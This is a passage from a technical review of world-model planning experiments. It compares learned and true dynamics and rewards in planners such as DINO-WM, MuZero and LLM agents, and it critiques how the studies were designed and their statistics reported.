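With DINO-WM, scoring failures rose from 12 to 82. Only the predictor had changed, so it must have caused the increase. JEPA-WM tolerated 6 and 5 bits well, but its scoring failures also rose at 4 bits. At 3 bits, the planner solved none of 32 development tasks with either network, and every failure was a scoring failure.

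This experiment makes a learned component worse instead of replacing it with a true one. It shows that bad dynamics are enough to cause scoring failures in an environment where search had been the main problem, but not that every scoring failure comes from the dynamics. Jia and colleagues also kept the search budget fixed, so they didn't test whether extra search stops helping, or starts to hurt, as precision falls. That would have directly tested whether worse dynamics cause a collapse.

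They did test whether the labels predict which repair works. One repair starts CEM from recorded demonstrations that begin and end in similar positions. The other ignores the dynamics and carries out the average of the 30 most similar demonstrations. Across the 96 tasks and the four precisions in the table, 188 of the planner's failures were fixed by exactly one of the two repairs. Of these, starting from demonstrations fixed 71 search failures and 32 scoring failures, while averaging fixed 5 search failures and 80 scoring failures.

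The labels are therefore informative about which repair works, though the evidence comes mainly from DINO-WM. For JEPA-WM alone, a match this close between labels and repairs would often arise by chance (p = 0.29). Averaging also had an advantage that has little to do with the dynamics. The experimenters chose demonstrations that ended with the pusher near its goal position, which PushT requires for success. In 54 of the 80 scoring failures that only averaging fixed, the other repair put the block in the right place but not the pusher.

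### Faults these tests can't find

Jia and colleagues made their swaps only when rescoring existing plans. They never ran CEM with the simulator as its dynamics or planned with the true reward. Their measurements therefore can't show whether searching with the true dynamics would lead CEM to new plans that the cost overrates, as in the earlier example with plan C.

Their tasks also suit the planning cost unusually well. On Meta-World, success means that the object and the hand both end within 5 cm of where the known solution left them, and the cost measures distance from a picture of that state. The known solution reproduces the picture exactly, so its real cost is zero even if the cost function is flawed. (The AUROC figures of 0.94 and 0.54 exclude the known solution.) A reward learned from human judgments does not have this advantage. Finding the dynamics at fault here is therefore weak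 evidence about planners whose goals are hard to show in a picture.

The known solution also has to fit within the planning horizon. In the usual version of Meta-World, the goal is 100 steps away and the planner looks only 30 steps ahead. In all 44 failures on that version, the first 30 steps of an expert's solution had no lower cost than CEM's best candidate. But even with perfect predictions, the first 30 steps of a good solution may end far from the goal picture, so this result can't show that the dynamics are at fault.

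The labels can also change with the distance to the goal. When Jia and colleagues moved the PushT goal from 30 steps away to 60 and lengthened the planning horizon to match, 13 of DINO-WM's 25 failures were scoring failures, compared with 3 of 20 before. With JEPA-WM, 18 of 19 failures were still search failures. An engineer who changes the network or the tasks therefore has to run the test again.

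### Imagined grasps

A planner that is itself a trained network can learn to exploit errors in the model's predictions. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a network to improve plans. It starts with a plan whose actions are all zero and revises it eight times, using the predicted cost and how that cost would change if each action changed. They trained the network entirely on predicted outcomes, so it learned whatever revisions lowered the predicted cost, whether or not the predictions were right.

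In some failures of the planner that used LeWorldModel in OGBench-Cube, the gripper missed the cube, but the learned dynamics predicted that the cube would stick to the arm. The predicted cube then moved to the goal while the real one stayed where it was.

To correct this, Sommer and Schilling ran the planner in the simulator, added the resulting episodes to the training data, fine-tuned the world model and retrained the planner. For goals 25 steps away, success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another world model, PLDM. That removed about a third of the failures with LeWorldModel and about half of those with PLDM. They also report far fewer imagined grasps with LeWorldModel.

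The result fits an explanation based on faulty dynamics, but the experiment didn't swap only the dynamics. The planner changed too, and fine-tuning could have changed the encoder, whose embeddings the planner's learned cost uses. The LeWorldModel gain was also only three or four episodes in 150. Running the original planner's final plans in the simulator and applying the original cost to the resulting frames would have isolated the prediction errors.

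The planning cost was also at fault in the same task. For goals 100 steps away, CEM with LeWorldModel succeeded 58.0% of the time when it minimized the distance between embeddings, and 77.7% of the time when it minimized a learned estimate of the remaining steps. Both versions used the same dynamics and the same number of candidates.

Jia and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, using two networks that other researchers had trained on recordings of real robots. All of the planner's failures on 90 tasks were scoring failures. The team first changed only the cost, so that it measured predicted change relative to standing still. This version had ranked recorded plans better in development tests. Then they restored the original cost and fine-tuned only the predictor on demonstrations from the kitchen, excluding those the test tasks were based on. The planner,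 CEM, needs no training, so it stayed the same throughout.

| Tasks solved, of 90 | DINO-WM | V-JEPA-2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Original predictor and cost | 75 | 80 |
| New cost only | 74 | 80 |
| Fine-tuned predictor only | 82 | 84 |

Better dynamics helped and the new cost didn't, which agrees with the diagnosis. The gain is modest, and treating the 14 demonstrations as the independent units gives a p-value of 0.047. A robot that stands still already solves 69 of the tasks, so there was little room to improve. The new cost may also have been a poor replacement, so the original cost could still be part of the problem.

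A better search can't correct a model's predictions, but it can avoid the plans for which they are wrong. Sommer and Schilling argue that no improvement in search can fix errors like the imagined grasps. But on the 112 Meta-World tasks, where every failure was a scoring failure, starting CEM from recorded demonstrations raised success from 45 to 88 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 72 with JEPA-WM. The dynamics, the cost and the number of candidates stayed the same. This search reached equally low predicted costs, but it stayed closer to the demonstrations, where a low predicted cost more often meant a good outcome.

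Whether the search or the dynamics is to blame for an overrated plan depends partly on the definitions used, because Yin and colleagues' broader "search error" can include what Jia and colleagues call a scoring failure.

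## What can be swapped when the components were trained together?

In the PushT and Meta-World planners, the predictor and the planning cost are separate pieces of software, so an experimenter can replace one without changing the other. This is harder in MuZero because all of its learned functions are trained together.

Its encoder turns recent screens or board positions into a hidden state, s⁰. For each imagined action, aᵏ, the dynamics function then predicts the reward and the next hidden state together:

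(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

A third function supplies the values and move probabilities that guide the search. Training runs the model through five steps of a recorded game and adjusts all three functions to improve the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities. Schrittwieser and colleagues don't require the hidden states to match the real state of the game, or even to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

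### Why the true reward can't read a hidden state

The true reward in Ms. Pacman depends on events in the game, such as eating a ghost. A hidden state is a list of numbers, and nobody knows which of them, if any, represent the ghost's position. The true reward function therefore can't take a hidden state as input.

Training doesn't settle what the numbers mean, either. Let h be the encoder and f the function that predicts values and moves. Take any reversible way of scrambling hidden states, T, and build a second agent that scrambles every state after computing it and unscrambles it before using it:

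h′(o) = T(h(o)), f′(s) = f(T⁻¹(s))

If its dynamics function does the same, the second agent makes exactly the same predictions as the first. The training loss depends only on the predictions, so it is the same for both codes. Two copies of MuZero trained from different random starting points could therefore use unrelated codes, in which case feeding one copy's hidden states into the other's reward function would produce meaningless reward predictions.

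The hidden state may also lack information needed to compute the true reward. Suppose a game awards points for red keys but not blue ones, and MuZero has wrongly learned that no key scores. Its hidden states may then leave out the colour of the keys. The reward output ignores colour and the dynamics don't supply it, so the error can't clearly be attributed to either one.

One way around this is to train a decoder to reconstruct the observation from the hidden state, then apply the true reward to the reconstruction. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) added such a decoder to MuZero in five tasks. Final scores hardly changed, and rapid learning began earlier in four of the five. The approach is therefore practical, but adding the decoder means training a new agent with different hidden states. The decoder would also add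 errors, as Pandya's readout did.

### What a simulator replaces

Because the learned dynamics function also produces the rewards, a simulator that fully replaces it supplies both the true dynamics and the true rewards, along with the true rules for when a game ends.

The dynamics function may even do some of the evaluation. In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero, an earlier program that plans with the real rules, although MuZero used a smaller network to evaluate each position. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each use of MuZero's dynamics function may deepen its understanding of the position. If so, a simulator would correct the predictions but discard that extra work. (Comparing MuZero with AlphaZero isn't a component swap, because they are two separately trained agents.)

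The render-and-encode method used for PushT would isolate the dynamics better. The simulator would supply only the next screen, and MuZero's own functions would encode it and predict the reward, value and next moves. These functions were trained on freshly encoded states, so the input would be familiar. This would show how much performance MuZero loses by predicting several steps ahead without encoding a new screen. The method still wouldn't allow the opposite swap, which needs a true reward function that accepts predicted hidden states as input.

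### Early results with a simulator

Hamrick and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents different search budgets, first with the learned model (the dynamics and reward together) and then with the simulator. When they combined the simulator with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper, the planner used only one learned component, the value function. So the simulator must have supplied the rewards as well as the next states.

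The table gives the rank correlation between score and search budget, for budgets up to 625 simulations per move. Negative figures mean that scores tended to fall as the budget grew. Figures marked with an asterisk could easily be due to chance.

| Task | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 0.72 | 0.95 |
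| Humanoid | 0.32* | 0.48 |
| Cheetah | 0.25* | 0.76 |
| Hero | −0.12* | 0.08* |
| Ms. Pacman | −0.23* | 0.97 |
| Minipacman (a simplified Ms. Pacman) | −0.39 | 0.46 |

In Minipacman, extra search lowered scores with the learned model and raised them with the simulator. Errors in the learned model therefore explain the drop in scores, but those errors could be in the dynamics, the reward or both.

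These correlations measure the consistency of the effect, not its size. At 25, 125 and 625 simulations, the simulator raised scores above the ordinary agent's by a median of only about 2 percentage points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where scores more than doubled at 625 simulations. But the simulator has information about when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent can't get from the last four frames it sees, so Hamrick and colleagues warn that a realistic model might not achieve the same gain.

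Hamrick and colleagues also tested Minipacman agents on new mazes after training them on 5, 10 or 100 others. With the learned model, scores improved very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the simulator, they held up for longer but began to fall at 3,125 simulations. The learned model therefore made scores drop much earlier, but they can also drop without it. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to errors in the value function and the policy network, which the agent still used with the simulator.

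Breadth-first search did far worse, and scores fell sharply with any amount of it, even with the simulator. In Sokoban, the agent has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to try each of them once. The agent then takes the action that leads to the highest estimated value, and it does much worse than it does by following its policy network without searching. The simulator has computed the five next states correctly, so the value function's estimates for some of them must be wrong. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that these estimates are least reliable after actions the policy network would rarely choose, because the agent has seldom experienced what follows.

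This comparison can't show how much of the damage came from dropping the policy network, because it changed several parts of the search at once. Breadth-first search also kept the highest value it found instead of averaging, and chose the action with the highest value instead of the one it had tried most often.

### A policy that still favours the old goal

Even if an experimenter could swap in the true reward, the policy network would still reflect the old one. At each step of a simulation, MuZero picks the action with the highest value of

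Q + c·π·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the action's average score so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and π is its probability according to the policy network. N is the number of times the search has tried any action from this state, and n is the number of times it has tried this one. Hamrick and colleagues used a version in which c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with N.

Suppose the true reward makes an action excellent, but the policy network gives it a probability of 0.1%. The excellent action starts with a Q of 0, while the favourite action has a Q of 0.5. After 50 tries of the favourite, the excellent action's total is still only about 0.009, so the search keeps choosing the favourite. The search would need more than 40,000 simulations to try the excellent action once. (MuZero adds random noise to the probabilities for the first move, but not for later ones.) The agent would behave as before, and the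 experimenter might wrongly conclude that its learned reward had been fine.

A policy network trained with search often performs nearly as well without it. When Hamrick and colleagues trained agents with search and tested them without it, the agents reached a median of 90% of the full agent's score across eight tasks, though only 56% in Go and 33% on Acrobot. So on most of these tasks, swapping a component during testing can affect only a small part of what the agent has learned.

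### MuZero without its guides

He, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, removed the value function and, in some tests, the policy network. They used three tasks without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout.

First, they measured how well MuZero's learned model predicts the total reward of a sequence of h actions:

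error = | Σ γᵏ·r(k) − Σ γᵏ·r̂(k) |, for k = 0 to h − 1

Here r(k) is the real reward at step k and r̂(k) the predicted one. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with h, even for actions the agent itself chose. They were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also poor at predicting the rewards of the better policies the same agents learned later. This seriously limits a planner, which can't improve by finding a better plan if its model scores that plan badly.

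He and colleagues then planned with the learned model and with the true one, replacing the value function with random continuations of the game. When they also removed the policy network, search with the learned model failed completely on the spacecraft task and Breakout. It worked somewhat on the pole task, but much less well than search with the true model.

Putting the policy network back helped. On the pole and spacecraft tasks, planning with the learned model now beat the policy network alone, given enough simulations, though it gained much less than planning with the true model. In Breakout, more simulations improved the planner, but it never beat the policy network alone. The learned model therefore limited the benefits of search but did not make performance collapse.

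The policy network also seems to protect the agent from errors in its own model. On the pole task, He and colleagues found that the network kept the search closer to familiar actions, where the predicted rewards were more accurate. Removing the network to test the model therefore exposes errors that the complete agent mostly avoids.

Without the value function and policy network, the comparison tests only the learned model, which still combines dynamics and reward. In the usual version of the pole task, the agent earns a point for every step until the pole falls. If MuZero predicts no point at step nine, the total reward error is the same whether it wrongly predicted a fall or correctly represented an upright pole and gave it the wrong reward.

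MuZero learns from the game's actual rewards, so errors like this may simply mean that it is bad at predicting when it will score. They don't show that it has a different goal.

### Rules written as programs

A program can keep the dynamics and reward completely separate. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game and five recorded games, and asked it to write a playable copy in Python. The copy has one function for moving to the next state, one for the reward and others for things like legal moves. A tree search then plans with the program. Both functions use the same readable description of the game state, so an experimenter could replace either one with the real game's version and test all four combinations of learned and true dynamics and rewards.

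Lehrach and colleagues replaced the whole program instead. In five games without hidden information, including Connect Four and backgammon, a planner using the written program played against one using the real game. Each ran 1,000 simulations per move, and neither was clearly better in any game. A swap had little error to remove, though in one game the planner with the written program also had a value function that its opponent lacked.

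Card games need another component, a function that works out which hidden cards are consistent with what a player has seen. The planner with the real game also received a correct version of this function. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) describes a specially built game in which a planner with a faulty version lost every match, although that version had passed 8,156 checks without a mistake. Swapping only the dynamics and reward would not have revealed the problem.

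Aguilar Martín also provides one of the cleanest reward swaps so far. In a chess variant on a five-by-five board, the player with more pieces wins if neither side has won after 100 moves. One version of the program leaves out this tiebreak and scores the game as a draw. The missing rule changes only who wins, so it belongs to the reward in the terms used here, although Aguilar Martín describes it as part of the dynamics.

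The table shows how planners with different programs scored against one with the true game, counting a draw as half a win. Both sides ran 600 simulations per move.

| Program | Average score |
|---|---|
| True game | 0.495 |
| No tiebreak, written by hand | 0.404 |
| No tiebreak, written by a language model | 0.345 |
| All rules, written by a language model | 0.471 |

The hand-written version differs from the true game only in the tiebreak, so the missing rule accounts for its drop of 9.1 percentage points (95% interval 6.5 to 11.7). The language model's version dropped further, possibly because it had other faults. Aguilar Martín used one search budget for this comparison, so we can't tell from it whether a larger budget would increase the loss.

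The usual accuracy check, which compares the program with the real one on random games, can miss this fault because the tiebreak decides only 2.5% of those games. A check of 40 independent games has a 36% chance of including no game decided by the tiebreak, and a check of 200 has a 0.6% chance. A planner encounters the tiebreak much more often, because the tiebreak decides about half of the games between competent players.

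Some programs contain no learned reward. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced OneLife, which learns the rules of a survival game from a single playthrough without seeing any rewards. The researchers then wrote the reward functions by hand. In each of three scenarios, they ran two fixed plans in the learned program and in the real game, and the same plan scored higher in both. For example, in a fight with zombies, making a sword first earned 2.0 points in the real game and 2.03 in the learned program, while fighting at once earned 1.0 and 1.67.

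The program ranked the plans correctly even though its predictions were often poor. It picked the real next state from 7 to 11 candidates only 18.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for guessing. But three correct choices between two plans aren't much evidence, since coin flips would get all three right one time in eight. A planner that searched thousands of plans might find some that rank well only because of the program's errors.

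OneLife would allow a more detailed swap than most agents because its dynamics consist of many small rules, such as the rule that mining stone requires a pickaxe. An experimenter could correct one rule at a time and see which correction changes the chosen plan.

When a planner's reward is a readable function, its goal in the narrow sense is written in the code, and a reader could notice that the tiebreak is missing. This is only the planner's goal, though, and the language model that wrote the program might pursue a different one if it chose the moves itself.

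### One language model in two roles

Some agents use the same language model to predict what an action will do and to score the result. The two steps share weights, but the prediction is text, so an experimenter can replace it before the model scores it.

Chen and Chen (2026) did this in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, using ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as finding a mug and heating it. At each of 1,590 decisions, a language model scored four possible actions. The researchers attached a different kind of note to each action and counted how often the model gave its highest score to an action on the shortest route to finishing the task.

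| Note attached to each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| True outcome, with newly seen objects hidden | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| True outcome in full | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The models did better with true outcomes but not with their own predictions. For the two larger models, though, most of the gain came from seeing objects they couldn't have known about, such as the contents of a closed cupboard. When Chen and Chen hid those objects, the gain fell from about 8 points to about 2.5. A fair estimate of how much prediction errors lower these models' scores is therefore much closer to 2.5 points than to 8.

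In one of Llama's decisions, the agent stood at a bin and could see the CD it needed. Taking the CD was the best action, and Llama scored it 7.34. Another option was to go to the bin, where the agent already was. Llama predicted that the agent would arrive and find the CD, which raised that option's score from 6.82 to 7.47, so the useless move scored highest. When Llama was given the true outcome, that nothing happens, the score dropped to 5.04.

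The prediction and the score often share the same mistake. Llama predicted success for 86% of impossible actions, and without notes its scores separated possible from impossible actions no better than chance. Qwen's predictions raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points over having no notes, more than Llama's own predictions did. Borrowing another model's predictions is a useful partial test when no simulator is available, because it can reveal knowledge that the scoring model lacks.

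Full games gave a different result. Qwen completed 81.3% of 134 games without notes, 90.3% with its own predictions and 88.8% with true outcomes. When Qwen predicted that the object it needed was in a place it hadn't visited, and went there, the object was there only 32% of the time. Judged only by the swap to true dynamics, Qwen's predictions would seem good enough, because the last two totals differ by only two games.

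Chen and Chen's explanation is that the predictions also work as reminders. Notes that only repeated what Qwen had last seen in each place raised success to 87.3%, and predictions attached to the wrong actions lowered it to 76.1%. Replacing a prediction with the true outcome therefore corrects the forecast but also removes any reminders the agent had written itself about its earlier observations and guesses.

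The opposite swap would score the model's own predictions with the true reward. Chen and Chen had a true measure of progress, the number of steps in the shortest remaining plan, but used it only to grade decisions. Computing this number also requires an exact game state, and a predicted description may leave out objects or describe something impossible. Without testing this swap, they can't show how much an agent that still relied on its own predictions would gain from better scoring.

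A language model may not act on the scores it gives when asked. Gemma completed 77.6% of games when it chose its actions directly, but only 70.9% when it scored its own proposed actions and took the highest. Correcting those scores could improve the planner without revealing what guided the direct choices.

Other experiments change only the scoring. In *Agent Alpha* (2026), a language-model agent uses tree search to operate a computer. Its success rate fell from 64.3% to 58.0% when a judge that compares possible actions was replaced by one that rates each action separately. How the agent scores actions therefore matters, but both judges are learned, so the result doesn't show how far either is from the true reward.

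Some agents also decide when to make predictions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) lets an agent choose at each step between simulating an action and carrying it out. As Chen and Chen summarise the result, agents rarely make good use of even an accurate simulator. Swapping in the true dynamics might therefore change little even when the agent's own predictions were poor, because the agent seldom runs the simulation or ignores its results.

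### Networks that plan internally

A recurrent network, which updates its internal activity repeatedly, can learn to play Sokoban without any separate dynamics or reward. It takes in the puzzle and outputs a move, and any planning it does happens inside the network. He and colleagues note that networks built to resemble planning have done well on similar puzzles without being trained to predict the next state.

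MuZero may have more in common with these networks than a diagram of its components suggests. For Sokoban, Hamrick et al. used a recurrent design from one such network as MuZero's dynamics function. He et al. suspect that MuZero's learned model helps mainly by giving it a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by letting it search for better plans.

An experimenter can still vary something like the search budget by letting the network update its internal activity several times before it makes a move. If it solved fewer puzzles with more updates, that would resemble a collapse. But there would be no dynamics or reward to replace, so the experimenter couldn't tell which kind of error was responsible.

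Changing the puzzle gives some evidence about which goal the network learned. Suppose the targets were next to walls in every training puzzle, and the experimenter now puts them in the middle of the room. If the network skilfully pushes every box to a wall, it has probably learned the wrong goal, like the agent that went to the coin's old position. If it fails without pursuing any clear goal, the test doesn't show why.

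Researchers can also train a small decoder to read planned moves from the network's internal activity, then alter that activity and see whether the agent's moves change. If they do, the network was using the plan. But a plan combines predictions with preferences. In Sokoban, a player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. One network might push a box into a corner because it wrongly predicts that the box can be moved out again, and another because it has learned to put boxes in corners. The decoder would find the same planned push in both.

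To tell them apart, the experimenter could try to decode what each network predicts will happen next. If the decoded plan later moves the box out of the corner, the network is probably wrong about the dynamics. If the plan ends with the box in the corner, the network may assign reward to leaving it there, or it may not have planned any further.

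## How have results been reported, and what do the reports leave out?

Few experimenters run all four combinations of learned or true dynamics with learned or true rewards. In the table below, a known formula and an exact distance to the target both count as true rewards.

| Study | Cells run | Search budget or horizon varied? | Sample | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2019) | True reward only; both true | Horizon in both cells, budget with learned dynamics | 4 runs per score | Means and standard deviations |
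| Hamrick and colleagues | Both learned; both true | Budget | 7 tasks | Rank correlations |
| Alrasheed and colleagues | Both learned; both true | Horizon | 20 episodes on each of 8 or 16 tasks | Exact McNemar test |
| *IMWM* | Both learned; true dynamics only | Budget, with learned dynamics only | 600 episodes per task | Averages over 12 sets of 50 |
| You and colleagues | Learned and true dynamics, each with two proxy costs | Budget, with learned dynamics only | 100 start–goal pairs per setting | Paired bootstrap intervals |
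| *Search or Scoring?* | All but true reward only, by rescoring | Budget | 168 tasks | Intervals that group related tasks |
| Pandya | True reward only; both true | No | 15 trained networks, 100 starts each | Paired intervals across networks |
| Singh | Both learned, with three costs | No | 50 episodes per comparison | Exact McNemar test |
| Yin and colleagues | Both learned, with two searches | No | 1,188 episodes per planner | Exact stratified test |
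| *When More Planning Hurts* | Both learned | Budget | 16 contexts from 8 scenes | Intervals that resample scenes |
| Bakshi and Bose | All four | Only how strongly the planner favours high scores | 2 tasks | Standard errors |

Researchers who have a formula for the reward rarely learn one as well. Those who plan towards an image of the goal replace the learned dynamics with the true ones but keep the learned cost, probably because the task's success rule can't be applied to embeddings. So for planners with a learned reward, the combination most often missing is learned dynamics with the true reward.

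Other researchers replace both components at once, which measures their combined harm but not how much each contributes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares a planner that uses learned dynamics and learned value estimates with one that simulates each plan and checks whether it succeeds. The two planners' success rates were nearly the same, and the paper concludes that the learned components generalize well. But simulation is slow, so the paper limited every planner to 1,000 plans, too few for the simulator planner to solve every task. That planner also sampled its plans without refining them, while the best learned planner used the cross-entropy method (CEM). A better search for the simulator planner might have widened the gap.

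*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) varies the planning horizon from 1 to 75 steps, but only with learned dynamics and a cost based on decoded physical states. If performance drops at long horizons, the cause could be the dynamics, the decoder or the search.

### The closest designs

No published study seems to have run all four cells at several search budgets. Bakshi and Bose ran all four, but their planner always compared 256 plans.

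You et al. combined learned and true dynamics with two planning costs, neither of which is the true reward. One is the usual squared distance between embeddings. The other is the length of the shortest path to the goal through a graph that links the embeddings of training images to their nearest neighbours. This graph cost is like measuring the distance between two towns by the road around a lake instead of straight across it. The table shows success rates for 100 start–goal pairs per row.

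| Task and steps to goal | Usual cost, learned to true dynamics | Graph cost, learned to true dynamics | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 | 92% to 84% | 100% to 100% | 8 |
| TwoRoom, 50 | 65% to 58% | 100% to 100% | 7 |
| TwoRoom, 75 | 24% to 19% | 94% to 100% | 11 |
| Cube, 25 | 44% to 56% | 59% to 76% | 5 |
| Cube, 50 | 44% to 52% | 53% to 71% | 10 |
| Cube, 100 | 31% to 38% | 50% to 74% | 17 |
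| PushT, 25 | 90% to 94% | 88% to 95% | 3 |
| PushT, 50 | 43% to 58% | 61% to 84% | 8 |
| PushT, 100 | 14% to 13% | 28% to 36% | 9 |

The interaction is positive in all nine rows. It averages 8.7 points, with a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 13.8 if we treat all the results as independent. For the farthest Cube goals, an experimenter who had only the usual cost would estimate that perfect dynamics add 7 points, while one who had the graph cost would estimate 24.

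You et al. varied the search budget only with the learned dynamics, so their experiment can't show whether the interaction grows with a larger search budget under the true dynamics. With the learned dynamics and the usual cost, quadrupling the number of candidates raised success by at most 3.2 points.

### Does one swap identify the bottleneck?

Both *IMWM* and You and colleagues put the true dynamics into a LeWorldModel-style planner for the two-room task. Neither saw an improvement with the usual cost, but they explained this differently. The introduction to *IMWM* says the bottleneck is "where the finite queries land, not how the world model predicts", whereas You and colleagues say the limit is "the cost geometry, not the search budget".

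Evidence points to both the search and the cost as causes of failure. *IMWM* prevented most of the failures by starting the search from a demonstration, and You et al., planning with the true dynamics, prevented all of them by changing the cost. If either change is enough, it is misleading to call the search or the cost "the bottleneck".

*IMWM* states its scope more carefully, saying that the result is "not a claim about arbitrary perfect models, alternative costs, or larger budgets". The statement still rules out the predictor's accuracy as the bottleneck on both tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the OGBench-Cube result, where substituting the true dynamics removed nearly a third of the failures.

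Singh states in the title that the objective is the bottleneck, but notes in the limitations section that the experiments cover one environment and one training run per set of weights. Singh also attributes the faulty distance measure to the method, because it appears in the original authors' weights and in a reproduction. But in two of the four sets of weights, the distance between embeddings kept rising with real distance, so the method doesn't always produce the fault.

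Alrasheed and colleagues write that their planner's weakness with distant targets "comes from the score, not from the predictor". Their simulator experiment does show that the weakness can occur without prediction errors. But in an appendix they say that both the scoring and the representation may matter for the farthest targets, and that prediction errors may explain part of the gap between their learned and simulator planners.

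The reports also give some results as shares, which are easy to mistake for measures of how much each cause contributes to failure. Lengthening the planning horizon improved the learned planner 29% as much as the simulator planner with one search budget and 39% as much with a larger one. In another test, using a learned model to choose among actions proposed by a separate robot-control network achieved 82% of the gain from choosing with the simulator. That figure covers only the seven tasks with room for improvement, and it doesn't mean that prediction errors cause 18% of the robot's failures.

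Swapping one component at one budget shows how much that replacement changed success with the reward, search method and budget used.

### How uncertain is an interaction?

If each cell has n independent episodes, the standard error of an interaction is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)) / n]

where the p's are the four success rates. When all four are near 50%, this is 1/√n, and the 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate.

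| Episodes per cell | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±28 |
| 100 | ±20 |
| 400 | ±10 |
| 1,600 | ±5 |

With 50 episodes per cell, an estimated interaction of 20 points could be anywhere from −8 to 48. The change in a swap's effect from one budget to another is just as uncertain, because it also involves four rates. The change in the interaction from one budget to another involves eight rates, which widens the interval to ±39 points.

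Using the same episodes in every cell narrows the interval, because some tasks are easier than others for every planner. If the outcomes in every pair of cells have a correlation of ρ, the interval's width is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, ±28 becomes ±20.

For a single swap on matched episodes, McNemar's test uses only the episodes whose outcome changed. With the original authors' weights, Singh's decoded-position cost turned 28 failures into successes and no successes into failures. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would have probability 2/2²⁸, or about 7 in a billion. With the other weights and nearby goals, the learned step count turned three failures into successes and one success into a failure (p = 0.625). Fifty episodes are therefore enough to detect a very large effect of one swap, but too few to measure how two swaps interact.

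Pandya did measure a different interaction, testing whether better training data helped more when each search started from a fresh proposal than when it started from the previous plan. Pandya trained 15 networks per type of data and tested each on 200 starts. The estimated extra benefit with fresh proposals was 4.8 points, and it was positive in 12 of the 15 training runs. The estimate stayed between 4.0 and 5.6 points when any one run was left out. Pandya also checked the results in the original version of PushT, but without one of the four combinations, so that check couldn't test the interaction.

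Episodes that share a source contain less information than their number suggests. The 96 PushT test tasks in *Search or Scoring?* come from 21 recordings, or about 4.6 tasks per recording. If outcomes from the same recording had a correlation of 0.2, the tasks would be worth about

96 / (1 + 3.6 × 0.2) = 56

independent ones. Jia and colleagues avoid overconfidence by treating the recordings as the units in their tests. Chen similarly counts eight scenes rather than 16 contexts.

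### Which tasks did they leave out?

*IMWM* reasonably left PushT out of its swap because the simulator's physics had changed. Its reason for leaving out Reacher is weaker. *IMWM* says that the learned planner was already competitive there, meaning that the new method barely improved on it. But the learned planner succeeded in about 83% of Reacher episodes, compared with 88% on Two-Room, which *IMWM* included, so Reacher had more failures for the true dynamics to fix.

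You et al. also left Reacher out of their swap because planning with the graph cost already solved every task at the two longer distances. Planning with the usual cost solved only 81% of tasks at the longest distance, so the true dynamics might still have helped with that cost.

Results also depend on how starts and goals are chosen. Following the practice for LeWorldModel, You and colleagues took theirs from episodes used to train the networks, which probably makes the learned dynamics look better than they would on unfamiliar episodes. Jia and colleagues tested PushT on recordings that neither network had seen, but they chose goals that the planner could reach within its horizon. They state this limit in their abstract, so readers are less likely to apply the diagnosis to distant goals by mistake.

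Fixing the main comparison in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever result looks best. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen compared a new planner with two conventional ones on 16 reserved scenes. To pass, the new planner had to solve at least three more tasks than each of the others, without taking longer. It solved one more than the first and six more than the second, but took 20% longer than the second, so Chen reports that it failed. Without this criterion, solving more tasks than both would have looked like a success.

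In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) first looked for patterns in 64 starting states per task, then tested those patterns on 256 new ones. They made 80 comparisons. With ordinary 95% intervals, about four would look significant even if there were no real differences, so they used intervals about 1.7 times as wide.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

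In *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of model designs by both prediction accuracy and task scores. They tested five designs on seven simulated tasks, using CEM to plan with each. One design predicted only rewards, and the others also predicted camera images. Task scores correlated more strongly with the accuracy of image predictions than with that of reward predictions, even though the planner chose plans by predicted reward.

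Part of the explanation is that agents that learn as they act gather different data. When Babaeizadeh and colleagues trained all the designs on the same recordings, some of the weaker ones caught up with the best. The designs that fitted the recordings best usually planned better, but they often weren't the ones that had done best when gathering their own data.

In one study, a planner using the true simulator sometimes scored lower than one using a learned model, for example when balancing a pole. The researchers take this as a sign that model accuracy and performance aren't clearly related. However, each curve averages only three runs, and the researchers note that the planner using the simulator could look only a limited distance ahead.

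Their summary score for the recorded data also hides failures. It is the 90th percentile of 100 test episodes, so an agent that scored 1,000 in 15 episodes and zero in the other 85 would get 1,000. On the ball-and-cup task, all five designs scored between 910 and 996, but readers can learn little from those scores about how often each design caught the ball.

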